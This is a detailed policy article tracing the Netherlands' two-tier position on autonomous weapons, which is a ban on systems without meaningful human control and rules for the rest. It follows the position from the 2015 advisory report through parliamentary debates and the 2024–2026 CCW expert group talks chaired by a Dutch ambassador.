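# The Netherlands' two-tier policy on autonomous weapons systems

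## How the Netherlands came to its 2022 position

Since June 2022 the Dutch government has taken a two-tier approach to autonomous weapon systems. It supports an international ban on fully autonomous systems, meaning those that operate outside meaningful human control. It wants international rules for all others, which it considers lawful under the right conditions and indispensable to its own armed forces.

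An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a human has decided to deploy it, selects and attacks targets matching preset criteria without further human action. One example is the Goalkeeper, which Dutch frigates carry to shoot down incoming missiles. Another is the Israeli Harpy, an unmanned aircraft that patrols an area and destroys radar stations whose emissions it detects. States have not agreed on a definition of these weapons or on exactly what meaningful human control requires. The term roughly means enough human judgement over a weapon's use for people to apply international humanitarian law and answer for the result. That law, also called the law of armed conflict, obliges attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters, keep harm proportionate and take precautions.

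International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties on weapons that may cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its parties can add protocols on new kinds of weapons. They held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016 and have met as a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) since 2017. The CCW decides by consensus, so any party can block a proposal, including those that are building the weapons. The *Letter of 17 June 2022 to the House of Representatives* (Hoekstra and Ollongren, 2022), in which the foreign and defence ministers set out the new policy, acknowledged that some states and civil society organisations wanted to move to another forum for this reason, as happened with anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. The ministers preferred to stay in the CCW because they doubted that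 a treaty without the major military powers could be effective.

### Human control without new law, 2015–2016

Two independent bodies shaped the Dutch position from the start. The Advisory Council on International Affairs (AIV) advises the government on foreign policy, including peace and security, and the Advisory Committee on Issues of Public International Law (CAVV) deals with legal questions. Their first joint report on the subject, *Autonome wapensystemen* (2015), put meaningful human control at the centre of Dutch policy.

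The advisers looked for human control across the whole targeting process. People choose the type of target and the weapon, plan the attack, estimate the harm to civilians and assess the effects afterwards. The machine only picks out the individual target and strikes it. On this reasoning, a weapon that nobody can recall after launch may still be under meaningful human control, provided people made informed choices beforehand. They derived this standard from existing law and saw no need for new rules.

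They also advised against a moratorium on fully autonomous weapons. They expected autonomous weapons to stay under human control for at least ten years, and saw no reason for a state to want anything else. Much of the underlying knowledge also had civilian uses, so it was hard to tell what a moratorium would stop. Only five of the CCW's 121 members at the time supported one.

The government's response of 4 March 2016, *Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie* (Koenders and Hennis-Plasschaert, 2016), accepted this reasoning. The two ministers rejected the development and use of fully autonomous weapons in advance, arguing that no state could meet its obligations under international law with them. They also saw no need for new rules, thought a moratorium unfeasible and planned to propose an interpretative guide to existing law in the CCW. The legal judgement behind the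 ban was therefore in place six years before the ban, but whether to write it into a treaty remained in dispute.

The Dutch peace organisation PAX thought the government was complacent. PAX (2015) responded to the advisers' report by raising the moral question of whether people should hand life-and-death decisions to machines at all. PAX (2016) then made five objections to the ministers' response: it showed too little urgency, used a definition so broad that it was meaningless, denied the dangers of proliferation and the dangers to global security, trusted weapon reviews too much, and neglected ethics. (Weapon reviews, or Article 36 reviews, are the legal checks of new weapons required by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions.) On ethics, the ministers had argued that the law of armed conflict and human rights treaties already covered many of the questions. Later events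 best supported the complaint about urgency, since the advisers themselves revised their position after six years.

### Calls for a treaty, 2018–2021

Dutch scientists signed an international petition against lethal autonomous weapons in 2018. The government supported the discussion but had not joined the countries that wanted a ban, Mols (2018) reported in *Ontwikkelaars AI spreken zich uit tegen killer robots*. In April 2019 eight parties in the lower house called for a treaty, or other binding rules, to control new potential weapons of mass destruction. Their motion condemned autonomous weapons without distinguishing fully from partially autonomous ones. The government replied that September that it did not favour extra rules written solely for possible future weapons. It argued that existing law also applied to new technology and that additional rules could hinder useful developments.

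By then the advisers' five-year deadline for a second look was approaching, and on 30 June 2020 the government asked them for an update. Dutch researchers in AI and robotics wrote an open letter aimed at this review. The undated letter, *Open brief van wetenschappers over autonome wapens*, in Dutch and English, is from mid-December 2020 at the latest, because Campus Fryslân's *CF Scientists against autonomous weapons* (2020), a University of Groningen news item of 15 December 2020, names three of the university's researchers as signatories. PAX's *Dutch scientists call for ban on killer robots* put the number of signatories at more than 150, and the list later grew to 177.

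The researchers asked the government to commit to a legally binding agreement guaranteeing meaningful human control over the use of force. They also wanted it to join international efforts to ban weapons without such control, and to declare that the Netherlands would never develop, acquire or deploy them. They feared a lower threshold for war, rapid escalation, a costly arms race and confusion over who is liable when something goes wrong.

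Salima Belhaj, an MP for the liberal party D66, brought much the same demand into parliament in May 2021. Belhaj (2021), in *Initiatiefnota van het lid Belhaj over Autonome Wapensystemen*, argued that the government had embraced meaningful human control without ever giving it concrete content. Fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, in her view, so this was the moment to set limits. She cited an Ipsos poll of February 2021 in which 59% of Dutch respondents opposed their use in war. Her first proposal was a treaty to ban fully autonomous weapons and guarantee human control over the others. She also wanted:

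- pressure on other countries to put Article 36 reviews into national law;
- a list of the steps in targeting that a human must perform;
- no Dutch, EU or NATO money for developing fully autonomous weapons;
- equipment on every Dutch autonomous weapon that records data;
- attention to the use of partially autonomous weapons when parliament considers a military mission.

The ministers replied on 28 June 2021 in the Dutch government's *Brief van de ministers van Defensie en van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2021). They shared the aim of human control but held that states first had to agree on what "human control" meant. They considered several other points settled because the Netherlands already urged others to carry out reviews, its new weapons recorded data, and every weapon available on a mission had passed a review. They promised to reconsider their position once the new advice arrived.

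In May 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross called for new legally binding rules. Derk Boswijk, a Christian Democrat MP, asked defence minister Henk Kamp in November whether he agreed. Kamp answered on 10 December that fully autonomous weapons were in effect already illegal and that existing law sufficed for the time being (Boswijk and Kamp, 2021, *Vragen van het lid Boswijk (CDA) aan de Minister van Defensie*). He saw little point in calling for new legal instruments while states disagreed about the core concepts.

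### The advisers change their minds

Kamp had received the advisers' new report two days before that answer. Its English edition, *Autonomous weapon systems* (AIV and CAVV, 2022), uses "semi-autonomous" for weapons that can remain under meaningful human control, which the government calls "partially autonomous".

The advisers did not think the law had changed since 2015, but they saw changes in weapons development and in relations between states. The United States, China and Russia were spending tens of billions of euros on new military technologies, and Israel, Turkey and South Korea were also developing autonomous weapons. By the advisers' figures, American investment in partially autonomous weapons was €3.3 billion in 2010, and the country's complete drone programme for 2021 came to an estimated €14 billion. Armed groups such as Islamic State were using drones. Rivalry between the major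 powers had made states more suspicious of one another and less willing to agree on rules. The most concrete product of the Geneva talks, a set of 11 guiding principles from 2019, was in the advisers' judgement too vague to govern what armies buy and use.

From this the advisers concluded that the Netherlands should press for regulation, because autonomous weapons were spreading without explicit rules and could lower the threshold for using force. They also concluded that it should invest in partially autonomous weapons, because its armed forces would face opponents who had them. The advisers' standard example was an incoming hypersonic missile, which is too fast for a human to stop. The two conclusions are compatible because the ban would cover only fully autonomous weapons, which the advisers thought no army could lawfully use anyway.

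The advisers still considered a moratorium inappropriate, partly because nobody can halt civilian research to prevent its military use. But they wanted a CCW protocol that explicitly banned fully autonomous weapons. They considered these weapons already unlawful, because the weapons cannot themselves apply the rules on distinction, proportionality and precaution, and wanted the protocol to remove any doubt.

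Parliament debated Belhaj's proposal on 13 December 2021, the day the CCW's five-yearly review conference opened. The lower house's record of the debate, *Verslag van een notaoverleg* (Tweede Kamer, 2021), shows that the sides were still far apart. Jeroen van Wijngaarden of the conservative-liberal VVD, wary of a treaty, wanted the Netherlands to side with its NATO allies rather than with Pakistan and Zimbabwe. He added that a fully autonomous weapon might one day be the only defence against a missile flying at nine times the speed of sound. Boswijk pointed to the treaty on cluster munitions, which more than a hundred countries had joined but the producers had not. Belhaj answered that other, more like-minded countries also wanted a treaty, and that persuading the rest would be easier before the technology matured.

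Kamp objected on procedural grounds, arguing that eight years of talks had produced no agreement on what an autonomous weapon is, and that without a definition states could not reach consensus on a treaty. Lisa van Ginneken of D66 thought states could settle the definitions while negotiating. She had a point, because waiting for agreed definitions gave any state that disliked a treaty an easy way to prevent one, although such a state would still have had a veto once negotiations began.

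The Dutch also used terms inconsistently. Kamp told the MPs that a Harpy that needs human permission to strike is under meaningful human control, while one that can strike without it is fully autonomous. The advisers listed the Harpy as partially autonomous without making that distinction.

### The letter of June 2022

Kamp promised a response within three months and predicted that it would merely refine the existing position. It took six months, and new ministers wrote it. Hoekstra and Ollongren went through the ten recommendations one by one:

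| Advisers' recommendation | Ministers' response |
|---|---|
| 1. Pay more attention to developments in autonomous weapons | Adopt it; will keep following them and argue for further regulation where possible |
| 2. Actively pursue a ban on fully autonomous weapons | Adopt it in full, with a warning that the ban needs very precise wording |
| 3. Take a more active role in developing rules for partially autonomous weapons | Adopt it |
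| 4. Call on states to put Article 36 reviews into national law | Adopt it in part |
| 5. Keep meaningful human control as the basis for those rules | Adopt it, but endorse no specific definition |
| 6. Develop and produce partially autonomous weapons with allies; cooperate on export control and investment screening | Largely accept it, but do not want to depend completely on any ally; also plan a conference on military AI |
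| 7. Encourage NATO allies to lead on common standards and on equipment that works together | Will argue for this more strongly |
| 8. Base policy on AI whose workings people can explain | Embrace it; the armed forces are already drawing up guidelines |
| 9. Make agreements with companies and scientific institutions on development and procurement | Endorse it |
| 10. Have the report updated | Accept it, without setting a date |

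The fourth recommendation met the most resistance. The advisers wanted states to disclose the results of their reviews. The ministers refused to make full disclosure mandatory, citing state security and commercial confidentiality, but urged countries to share results where possible. The ministers also wanted each state to decide whether to meet the duty through legislation or other means, to avoid discouraging countries that had yet to set up a procedure. They declined to let the Dutch review committee coordinate consultations with companies and research institutes, because its job is to give legal advice and not to make policy.

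The ministers sorted the countries in the Geneva talks into four groups:

1. countries that consider existing international law adequate and want no further measures;
2. countries that want existing law clarified but are not, or not yet, willing to embrace a ban or new obligations;
3. countries that want both prohibitions, for example of fully autonomous weapons, and obligations for the weapons that remain permissible;
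4. countries that want to ban a large number of autonomous weapons and to place far-reaching obligations on the rest.

They wrote that the Netherlands had long belonged to group 2. They moved it to group 3 by supporting a ban on fully autonomous weapons and rules for other autonomous weapons.

Kamp's prediction was right about the substance of the policy, as the government had rejected fully autonomous weapons since 2016 and still wanted to use other autonomous weapons. But the prediction was wrong about the diplomacy, because the government changed its approach to a ban. In December 2021 it saw little sense in asking for new instruments before states agreed on the terms. By June 2022 it was ready to work for a ban, possibly in a new CCW protocol, although the terms were as contested as before. This gave researchers the support for a ban that they had asked for in 2020. However, the government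 did not promise to stay away from fully autonomous weapons entirely, because ministers reserved the right to study those of potential adversaries.

The move also distanced the Netherlands from some close partners. A year earlier the Dutch government had placed itself in a large middle group with the United States, the United Kingdom and Sweden, all of which held that existing law was sufficient for the time being. Van Wijngaarden had warned against such a step. The ministers partly addressed this concern by insisting that every state actively developing autonomous weapons should join the ban, which made their goal considerably harder to reach.

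## What would be banned and what would be regulated

The ministers who adopted the two-tier approach in June 2022 used a test, rather than a list, to define which weapons they wanted to ban. The test differs from the one their advisers had proposed.

### Two tests for the ban

AIV and CAVV used the absence of meaningful human control as their test for a ban. They described fully autonomous weapons as systems that teach themselves rules and leave people either no part in the attack or no chance to intervene. Hoekstra and Ollongren accepted this advice, but closed their letter by calling for an explicit ban on weapons that "cannot be used in accordance with international law", a test based on legality rather than human involvement.

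The government assumed that both tests cover the same weapons. In the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Brief van de Minister van Defensie* (2021), a letter to parliament of 7 December, Kamp treated every autonomous weapon outside meaningful human control as unlawful. If he was right, a treaty could use either test, but states have not agreed that all such weapons are unlawful.

The two tests sometimes give different answers. An autonomous gun that fired blinding lasers, which a CCW protocol already bans, would fail the ministers' test however closely people controlled it. This difference matters little, because the gun would be illegal even if it were not autonomous. A harder case is a ship's gun that fires only at missiles far from any other vessel, but that nobody can switch off once it is active. The lack of any chance to intervene counts against it under the advisers' test, but it is hard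 to say which rule of war it would break.

The word "cannot" makes the ministers' test narrower still. Read literally, the test bans only weapons that have no lawful use, and most weapons have one, for example over an empty stretch of sea. A state that trusts its machines to tell soldiers from civilians could sign such a ban without giving up any of its weapons. Hoekstra and Ollongren warned that an excessively narrow definition could leave the ban without practical effect. The advisers' test reduces this risk by specifying that a banned weapon lacks human control, but it only works if states agree on what human control is.

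The ministers did not settle which weapons would be banned when they defended their letter in parliament on 5 October 2022. According to the lower house's record of the debate, *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (Tweede Kamer, 2022), Hoekstra said the ban concerned fully autonomous weapons that also conflict with international law. As he understood it, these were systems in which human judgement no longer played any part. On a strict reading, a weapon would be banned only if it were both fully autonomous and in conflict with international law. Ollongren spoke of "self-thinking" systems that choose a target and decide whether to attack it, and said such systems did not yet exist. A ban on those alone would not affect any weapon that armies had at the time.

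### Why the ministers speak of human judgement

The ministers declined to define meaningful human control because the control a weapon needs depends on the situation. They also feared that a poor definition might outlaw existing air defences or outlaw nothing. States in Geneva were using several competing terms, including "sufficient" and "appropriate" human control.

The ministers preferred the phrase "preserving human judgement". International humanitarian law places the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution on the individuals who plan, authorise or carry out an attack. They must judge, for instance, whether a person or building has special protection, as a hospital does. The ministers saw control over the weapon as a means of preserving this judgement. The wording also had a diplomatic advantage, because the states in Geneva had already agreed that human judgement needed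 to be preserved.

Belhaj considered this too vague, and in the October debate she called the existing practice close to guesswork. She asked whether the armed forces should wait to deploy armed autonomous systems until the ministry had worked out meaningful human control and put it into practice. Ollongren replied that control had to be the starting point from research onwards, but she did not accept the condition. Belhaj's request was reasonable, because even without a single formula for all weapons, a ministry can write down how much control the use of each weapon it buys requires and where.

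### Criteria for the weapons that stay legal

For partially autonomous weapons, the ministers regarded the advisers' criteria as a good basis for regulation:

- the type of target;
- how long the weapon operates;
- the size of the area;
- the circumstances;
- what people and machine need in order to work together effectively.

They contrasted an incoming missile on the open sea with a chaotic fight in a densely populated area, and wrote that the two call for different restrictions and different degrees of control. They did not work out the example, but the criteria explain the difference:

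| Criterion | Missile approaching a ship at sea | Fighting in a crowded city |
|---|---|---|
| Type of target | A missile, recognisable by its speed and course | People, vehicles and buildings, many of them civilian |
| Duration | Seconds or minutes | Hours or days, while the situation keeps changing |
| Area | The airspace around the ship | Streets and homes |
| Circumstances | Few or no civilians nearby | Civilians, wounded and surrendering soldiers close to the fighting |
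| Human-machine interaction | The crew allows automatic fire in advance and can stop it | An operator needs time and information to judge each attack |

At sea, the crew can make the important judgements before the missile appears, but this is not possible in the city, where much of what makes an attack lawful or unlawful becomes clear only shortly before it happens.

People can also build in control long before a weapon reaches the battlefield. Hoekstra and Ollongren named development, procurement, testing and personnel training as stages for this, and wanted companies and research institutes to take part during development. AIV and CAVV advised the ministry, when buying a weapon, to check what its developers had done to counter automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, and to cover this in contracts. When the weapon is used, the person who decides must understand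 the information involved and the weapon's surroundings. Control at the earlier stages cannot replace this understanding, because designers cannot know who will be present during an attack.

These criteria are meant for armed conflict. The ministers agreed with their advisers that human rights law governs deadly force outside it and limits law enforcement more strictly than the law of armed conflict limits combat.

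### A hypothetical drone

The criteria are easiest to test on a loitering munition, a weapon that stays above an area until it finds a target. The Dutch defence ministry has a committee for reviewing weapons, the Advisory Committee on International Law and the Use of Conventional Weapons (AIRCW), which has advised on this class. Ollongren told parliament that the committee distinguished three types:

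1. weapons that attack only when a human orders it;
2. weapons that select and attack targets by preprogrammed parameters, while a human may still be able to stop them;
3. weapons that select and attack targets by such parameters on their own.

The committee had fewer legal and ethical objections to type 1 than to the other types. A human still has to order the attack, so type 1 is not an autonomous weapon in the usual sense.

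Suppose the Dutch army bought a type 2 drone that uses a camera to search for tanks, and sent it over a few square kilometres of farmland for 20 minutes. An enemy tank unit is hiding there, and civilians have left the area. The target is specific, the search is short, the area is small, and an operator can call off a strike, so the drone would belong in the regulated tier and this use of it would probably be lawful.

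On a second mission, the same drone spends two hours over a city, and its operators have added pickup trucks to the target list. Civilians also drive pickup trucks, and nobody can know at launch who will be in them two hours later. A human would have to assess every strike, with enough time to refuse it. Without that safeguard, the criteria would rule out the mission, but not the drone itself.

If the enemy jammed the radio link during the first mission, the operator could no longer stop an attack. By the advisers' 2015 reasoning, the choices people made before launch could be enough control, but their 2022 report associates having no chance to intervene with having no control. Kamp's explanation of the Harpy was stricter than either. He would have called the drone fully autonomous even with a working link, because it can strike without permission. Hoekstra and Ollongren did not choose between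 these readings.

In a debate on 28 January 2026, the VVD's Erkens noted that both Russia and Ukraine use AI to guide loitering munitions in the last phase of flight to get around jamming (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een commissiedebat*, 2026). A rule that requires a working link until impact would exclude such autonomous attacks, while one that accepts decisions made before launch would allow them and would have to set strict limits on time, area and target instead.

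### Attacks on people

Campaign groups object most strongly when the target is a person. In the October 2022 debate Jasper van Dijk, speaking for the Socialist Party and the Labour Party, cited the Red Cross's view that autonomous weapons must never target people. He also quoted an opinion article by Daan Kayser and PAX's Jip van Dort that urged governments to set limits while they still could. Stop Killer Robots, the international campaign that includes PAX, wants a treaty that bans machines from targeting people.

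Hoekstra disagreed, arguing that the law of armed conflict already distinguishes combatants from non-combatants and requires proportionality, and that Dutch policy should follow it. Ollongren added that this law protects civilians and that the ministry must carefully test new weapons for compliance with it and for meaningful human control.

Their reply is correct about the law, since soldiers are lawful targets, but it does not solve the practical problem of recognising soldiers whom the law protects because they are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. A camera can recognise a tank much more easily than a surrender. Van Dijk said that the AIRCW itself had concluded that autonomous weapons cannot tell civilians from soldiers, or active soldiers from those out of action. Ollongren answered that the advice concerned loitering munitions, a very specific type of weapon, but she did not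 dispute the conclusion.

A ban on targeting people would be easier to apply than a test of human control, and it could still allow missile defences. But it would prevent Dutch forces from using an autonomous weapon against enemy infantry even where no civilians were present, while an opponent outside the treaty could do so. According to Hoekstra and Ollongren, the European Defence Fund, which pays for joint military research in the EU, already does not fund lethal autonomous weapons that leave no scope for meaningful human control over targeting decisions in attacks on humans. This restriction is weaker than the Red Cross rule because it accepts such attacks when people keep control.

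### What the ban would leave alone

The ministers wanted to keep the Goalkeeper and the Patriot, a ground-based air defence system, out of any ban. Ollongren explained that a crew decides where to point the Goalkeeper and whether it may respond automatically, and can stop it. She called such weapons automatic, while Belhaj called the Goalkeeper semi-autonomous in the same debate. The Goalkeeper meets the criteria well, as it defends a small area against recognisable targets for a short time, though critics could see the exemption as designed to fit weapons the Netherlands already owns.

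It is less clear how the policy would treat future defences. The VVD's Valstar asked the government not to support a ban until it was clear whether it would cover underwater drones that protect seabed infrastructure, or defences against hypersonic missiles. In his view, the Netherlands could not ban weapons out of supposed moral superiority and then expect the Americans to defend it with them. Hoekstra replied that even experts could not yet predict which variants would appear.

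Valstar also wanted ways to verify that potential opponents follow the rules. Hoekstra agreed that a ban makes sense only if states can check and enforce it. This would be difficult with a test based on human control, because the same drone could wait for approval or strike without it, depending on its software settings, and inspecting the aircraft alone would not show how an army uses it.

The other exception is for research on adversaries' fully autonomous weapons. The ministers wanted the Dutch armed forces to do this research with allies. Defending against a weapon requires knowing how it works, but the ministers did not say where research ends and development begins, for example whether the forces may build a working copy to test their defences. A treaty would have to define that boundary, because otherwise any state could describe its own weapons programme as research on an adversary's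 weapons.

### Checks before a weapon enters service

No treaty contains the ban yet, so the main check on Dutch weapons is the Article 36 review. The AIRCW committee carries out the review and advises the minister of defence, who decides whether the armed forces may use the weapon. The committee publishes its advice online, but can leave out commercially confidential or operationally sensitive information. Outsiders may therefore be unable to see why a weapon passed. In 2022 the government promised to explore giving the committee a basis in law.

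The ministers took the demand for explainable AI to mean that people must always be able to trace and explain a weapon's mathematical models and the data behind them. It must also be clear who is in control at each point and who is responsible for what. The defence ministry's guidelines would cover how to document the workings and choices of algorithms, and commercial products would have to comply.

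This standard is demanding for a weapon like the hypothetical drone. Image recognition usually relies on neural networks, which learn from examples, and even their developers can only partly explain individual results. A literal reading of the requirement could therefore keep such a drone out of service. A looser reading might accept thorough testing and a clear record of the training data, but the ministry would then be relying on evidence that the system works, with only a partial explanation of why.

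If the use of a weapon breaks the law, the state that used it can be held responsible, and people involved in its development or use may face prosecution or civil claims. AIV and CAVV also suggested strict state responsibility, particularly for technical failures, which would make a state answer for the damage even if it was not at fault. Hoekstra and Ollongren noted that existing law did not provide for this and promised to explore it.

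When Belhaj repeated her request for information about these weapons before military missions, Ollongren was sympathetic but committed only to reporting back in January 2023.

### The 2026 plans for unmanned weapons

These checks must now cover a much larger programme. In June 2026 defence minister Yeşilgöz and state secretary Boswijk, who as an MP had questioned Kamp in 2021, presented a new Defence White Paper. Dutch IT Channel's *Defensie zet onbemande systemen centraal* reported that unmanned systems are to deliver more than half of the armed forces' operational effects within five years. The plans cover aircraft, vehicles, boats and robots, according to Nieuws.nl's *Onbemande systemen worden de norm bij de Nederlandse krijgsmacht* (2026), and NL Times' *Dutch military to expand drone warfare across all forces* (2026) reported that the ministry links them closely to digitalisation.

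The target does not contradict the two-tier policy, because unmanned does not mean autonomous. Ollongren made this distinction in 2022 about the Reaper, a drone flown remotely by people. But large numbers of remotely flown drones need many operators and working radio links, which gives armed forces a reason to hand more tasks to software. In the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Brief van de minister en staatssecretaris van Defensie* (2026), a letter of 2 July on producing unmanned systems, the ministers wrote that speed was necessary to avoid falling behind. They also wanted to produce more than the opponent, and more cheaply. Faster procurement leaves less time for legal reviews, and a software update can change how a weapon selects targets after the weapon has passed its review.

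On 24 September 2026, parliament's defence committee asked the cabinet to explain how it deals with these risks, including safety and legal responsibility. The Dutch government replied on 15 October with a letter, *Risico's en regulering van onbemenste systemen en AI* (2026). The committee's request covered development, acquisition and deployment, much the same stages at which Hoekstra and Ollongren had wanted to build in human control.

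### Would human control make the forces too slow?

Some MPs worry instead that the Netherlands will restrict itself while its opponents do not. In 2022 Boswijk asked how ethical it was to leave a country vulnerable, or to send soldiers into a fight that machines could handle. He thought people could no longer repel a large drone swarm unaided. He could imagine allowing certain autonomous weapons for air defence at fixed sites and on ships, with different rules for more mobile weapons. In January 2026 Erkens praised the focus on human control but warned against naivety. He cited a warning from the German defence company Helsing that swarms able to decide faster than any human might be only months away, and asked whether the Netherlands was limiting its companies unnecessarily.

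Ruben Brekelmans, then defence minister, replied that no specific international rules on military AI existed and that Dutch law did not hold companies back more than opponents' laws did. He wanted common rules so that states could hold violators to account and perhaps impose sanctions, but not rules that would leave Dutch forces behind their opponents.

The objection about speed is strongest against a demand that a human approve every strike. Van Lanschot of the Christian Democrats moved towards that demand in the same debate by insisting on a "human in the loop", the usual term for a system that waits for human approval. The 2022 policy does not require approval of every strike. It allows a ship's crew to authorise automatic fire in advance, so human control need not slow missile defence. In a crowded city, human control could slow an attack considerably, because someone may have to look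 at each target first.

Brekelmans's condition makes sense for new rules that states are free to accept or refuse, but it cannot apply to the duties the Dutch ban is based on, because the law of armed conflict binds the Netherlands even when its opponents ignore it. If a swarm moves too fast for anyone to protect the civilians below, Dutch forces may not use it there, whatever the other side does.

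## Dutch diplomacy in the Geneva weapons talks

### The choice of forum

Hoekstra and Ollongren preferred the CCW to a separate treaty process because the major military powers take part in it. If those powers stayed outside a treaty, Dutch forces might still face the weapons it banned. The government has kept to this preference. The Kingdom of the Netherlands' *Working Paper* (2024), submitted to the CCW's annual meeting that November, describes the convention as indispensable for balancing humanitarian principles with military considerations, and as an inclusive forum for dealing with new means of warfare.

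Campaigners give more weight to the veto those powers hold there, and point to the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions. In both cases the states that wanted a ban stopped waiting for the CCW and negotiated among themselves. The resulting treaties contain clear prohibitions, but several large producers and users of the weapons never joined them.

In the early 2000s, the parties to the CCW agreed to negotiate on explosive remnants of war, such as unexploded shells, which led to a new protocol. This shows consensus can produce law, although a duty to clear up old munitions restricts an army much less than a ban on a new weapon.

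Later in 2022 the Netherlands joined six other European states, including France and Germany, in proposing the two-tier approach to the GGE. They wanted to outlaw weapons that operate completely outside human control and to regulate other autonomous weapons.

### A Dutch ambassador in the chair

In 2023 the CCW's parties gave the GGE three years to formulate elements of an "instrument", by consensus and "without prejudging its nature". The wording allowed states that wanted a treaty and states that wanted voluntary guidelines to work on the same text. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador in Geneva, chaired the group from 2024 to 2026.

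He described the process in September 2026 to the committee preparing the CCW's next review conference. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an automatic transcript of that session, the group met for ten days each year, and he held many informal consultations in between. At the group's second session in 2024, he introduced the rolling text, a draft that combined states' proposals, and he kept revising it until the group finished.

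As chair, In den Bosch had to find wording that no state would block, even if his own government would not have chosen it. He also represented the Netherlands. At the UN in New York in October 2025, in a statement by the Kingdom of the Netherlands (2025) on conventional weapons, he made clear that he was speaking "in my national capacity". In Geneva he presented the GGE's report as chair and told delegates that it was no single delegation's preferred outcome. The rolling text is therefore poor evidence of what the Dutch government wants, and its omissions are not necessarily Dutch concessions. Still, whoever writes the draft has some influence over which proposals states discuss and in what form.

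The Netherlands made no national statement in the opening debate of the preparatory meeting, according to the transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* (2026). The European Union, speaking for all its members, welcomed the GGE's work and promised to build on it, but did not ask for treaty negotiations. Austria and Ireland supported the EU statement and then asked for negotiations themselves.

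### What the rolling text contained

The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), in its 18 December version, shows how far the group had come before its final year. The wording was provisional because the group treated nothing as agreed until everything was agreed.

The draft begins with a characterisation, a looser term than a definition. It covers any combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a person has set the target parameters in advance, or if an army uses it only to destroy objects. A Goalkeeper in automatic mode and a Harpy that strikes without an operator's approval both seem to qualify. States could accept such a broad description because it bans nothing and the draft allows them to exclude certain types of system later.

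The prohibitions come next. They cover:

- weapons that by their nature cause unnecessary suffering, strike indiscriminately or otherwise cannot comply with international humanitarian law;
- any use in which people cannot anticipate and limit the weapon's effects as that law requires in the circumstances;
- attacks on civilians and civilian objects.

The first prohibition resembles the legality test in the Dutch ministers' 2022 letter and has the same weakness: it would cover few weapons, because almost all have some lawful use. The second is more useful because it depends on the circumstances. It could rule out sending the previous section's hypothetical drone over a city for two hours, but allow it to search empty farmland for tanks. None of the prohibitions uses the Dutch advisers' test, the absence of meaningful human control.

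Human control appears instead as a condition for lawful use. The draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and states should ensure it through measures that include:

- a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations;
- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks;
- safeguards against the system significantly changing its own mission without human intervention, for example by learning during an operation;
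- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it destroys or disables itself;
- a defined perimeter, and use against military objects only.

The phrase "context-appropriate" fits the Dutch view that the necessary control depends on the situation. The limits in the second measure are close to the criteria that the Dutch ministers endorsed. The fourth measure may also answer the question the ministers left open about jammed radio links, because a timer that makes a drone destroy itself might be enough control. The fifth measure goes further than Dutch policy. Read literally, it would keep autonomous weapons from attacking soldiers, as the Red Cross wants. However, the draft uses "should" for all these measures, so states could depart from them.

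The draft also has a counterpart to the Dutch plan to study adversaries' fully autonomous weapons. States could keep, acquire or transfer unlawful systems only for training and developing countermeasures. They could have no more than the minimum necessary and would have to destroy them afterwards. The exception does not mention manufacturing, so it is unclear whether a state could build a copy to test its defences.

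### The report of September 2026

In March 2026 the number of states willing to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text rose from over 40 to over 70. At the final session, Brazil, speaking for 47 states, and Algeria, speaking for the CCW's African members, both asked for negotiations. Ireland said the supporters were a majority of the convention's parties, but a majority was not enough under the consensus rule.

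The group adopted its report by consensus on Friday 4 September, after a meeting that ran into Saturday morning. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. Delegates' statements to the preparatory committee the following week show what the agreement cost:

| Subject | Rolling text, December 2025 | Report, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Characterisation of the weapons | Provisional | Agreed, with an interpretive statement by the chair |
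| Ban on use when people cannot anticipate and limit the effects | Included | Dropped |
| Human judgement and control | Needed for lawful use, with a list of measures | Kept, with fewer measures |
| Human say over changes to a weapon's mission | Included | Dropped |
| Legal review after significant modifications | Included | Dropped |
| Ethical considerations | Included | Dropped |
| Human responsibility, which cannot pass to a machine | Included | Kept |

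Ireland also regretted that the report omitted passages on predictability, reliability and traceability from the chair's draft of 5 June. Hoekstra and Ollongren had insisted that people must always be able to trace and explain how a weapon works, so the group, under a Dutch chair, adopted a report that was weaker than Dutch policy on traceability.

States disagreed about whether the report kept the two-tier approach. Spain, France and India said it did, while Cuba listed it among the omissions. Brazil's description, that the prohibitions remained in diluted form, is probably the most accurate. The Red Cross similarly criticised the report for mostly recalling general principles of existing law and giving little operational guidance to those who develop and use the weapons.

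The United States, by contrast, argued that the group had simply run out of time on some subjects, including when states should review modified systems. This gap matters for weapons that receive software updates. *Human Responsibility and Accountability* (Willemsen, 2026), an analysis from the Dutch research institute HCSS, found that the report placed few direct obligations on the companies that develop autonomous functions. It recommended continuous legal reviews of modified systems and stronger technical standards.

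In den Bosch called the agreed elements "a monumental result". The Netherlands welcomed a significant breakthrough, according to The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026), which noted that the agreement was not binding. The praise is most justified for the characterisation, which gave states at least the working description of the weapons that Kamp had found lacking in 2021.

### Proposals for a new mandate

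The GGE's mandate had ended, and the parties had to decide at the Seventh Review Conference in November what to do next. Russia told the preparatory committee that existing law was sufficient, that states should choose their own forms of human control, and that the GGE should remain a place for discussion. The United States wanted several more years of expert work and voluntary exchanges about national practice. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and many others insisted on a mandate to negotiate.

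Nearly all of them wanted to stay in the CCW. South Africa, which favoured negotiations, warned that moving to another forum would deepen divisions. Singapore accepted that many people saw a binding treaty as the gold standard, but argued that a premature one would hardly be effective if the states with the most capable weapons stayed out. The Netherlands had made nearly the same argument in 2022. Panama was more critical of the convention's record and complained that some states were using consensus as a veto.

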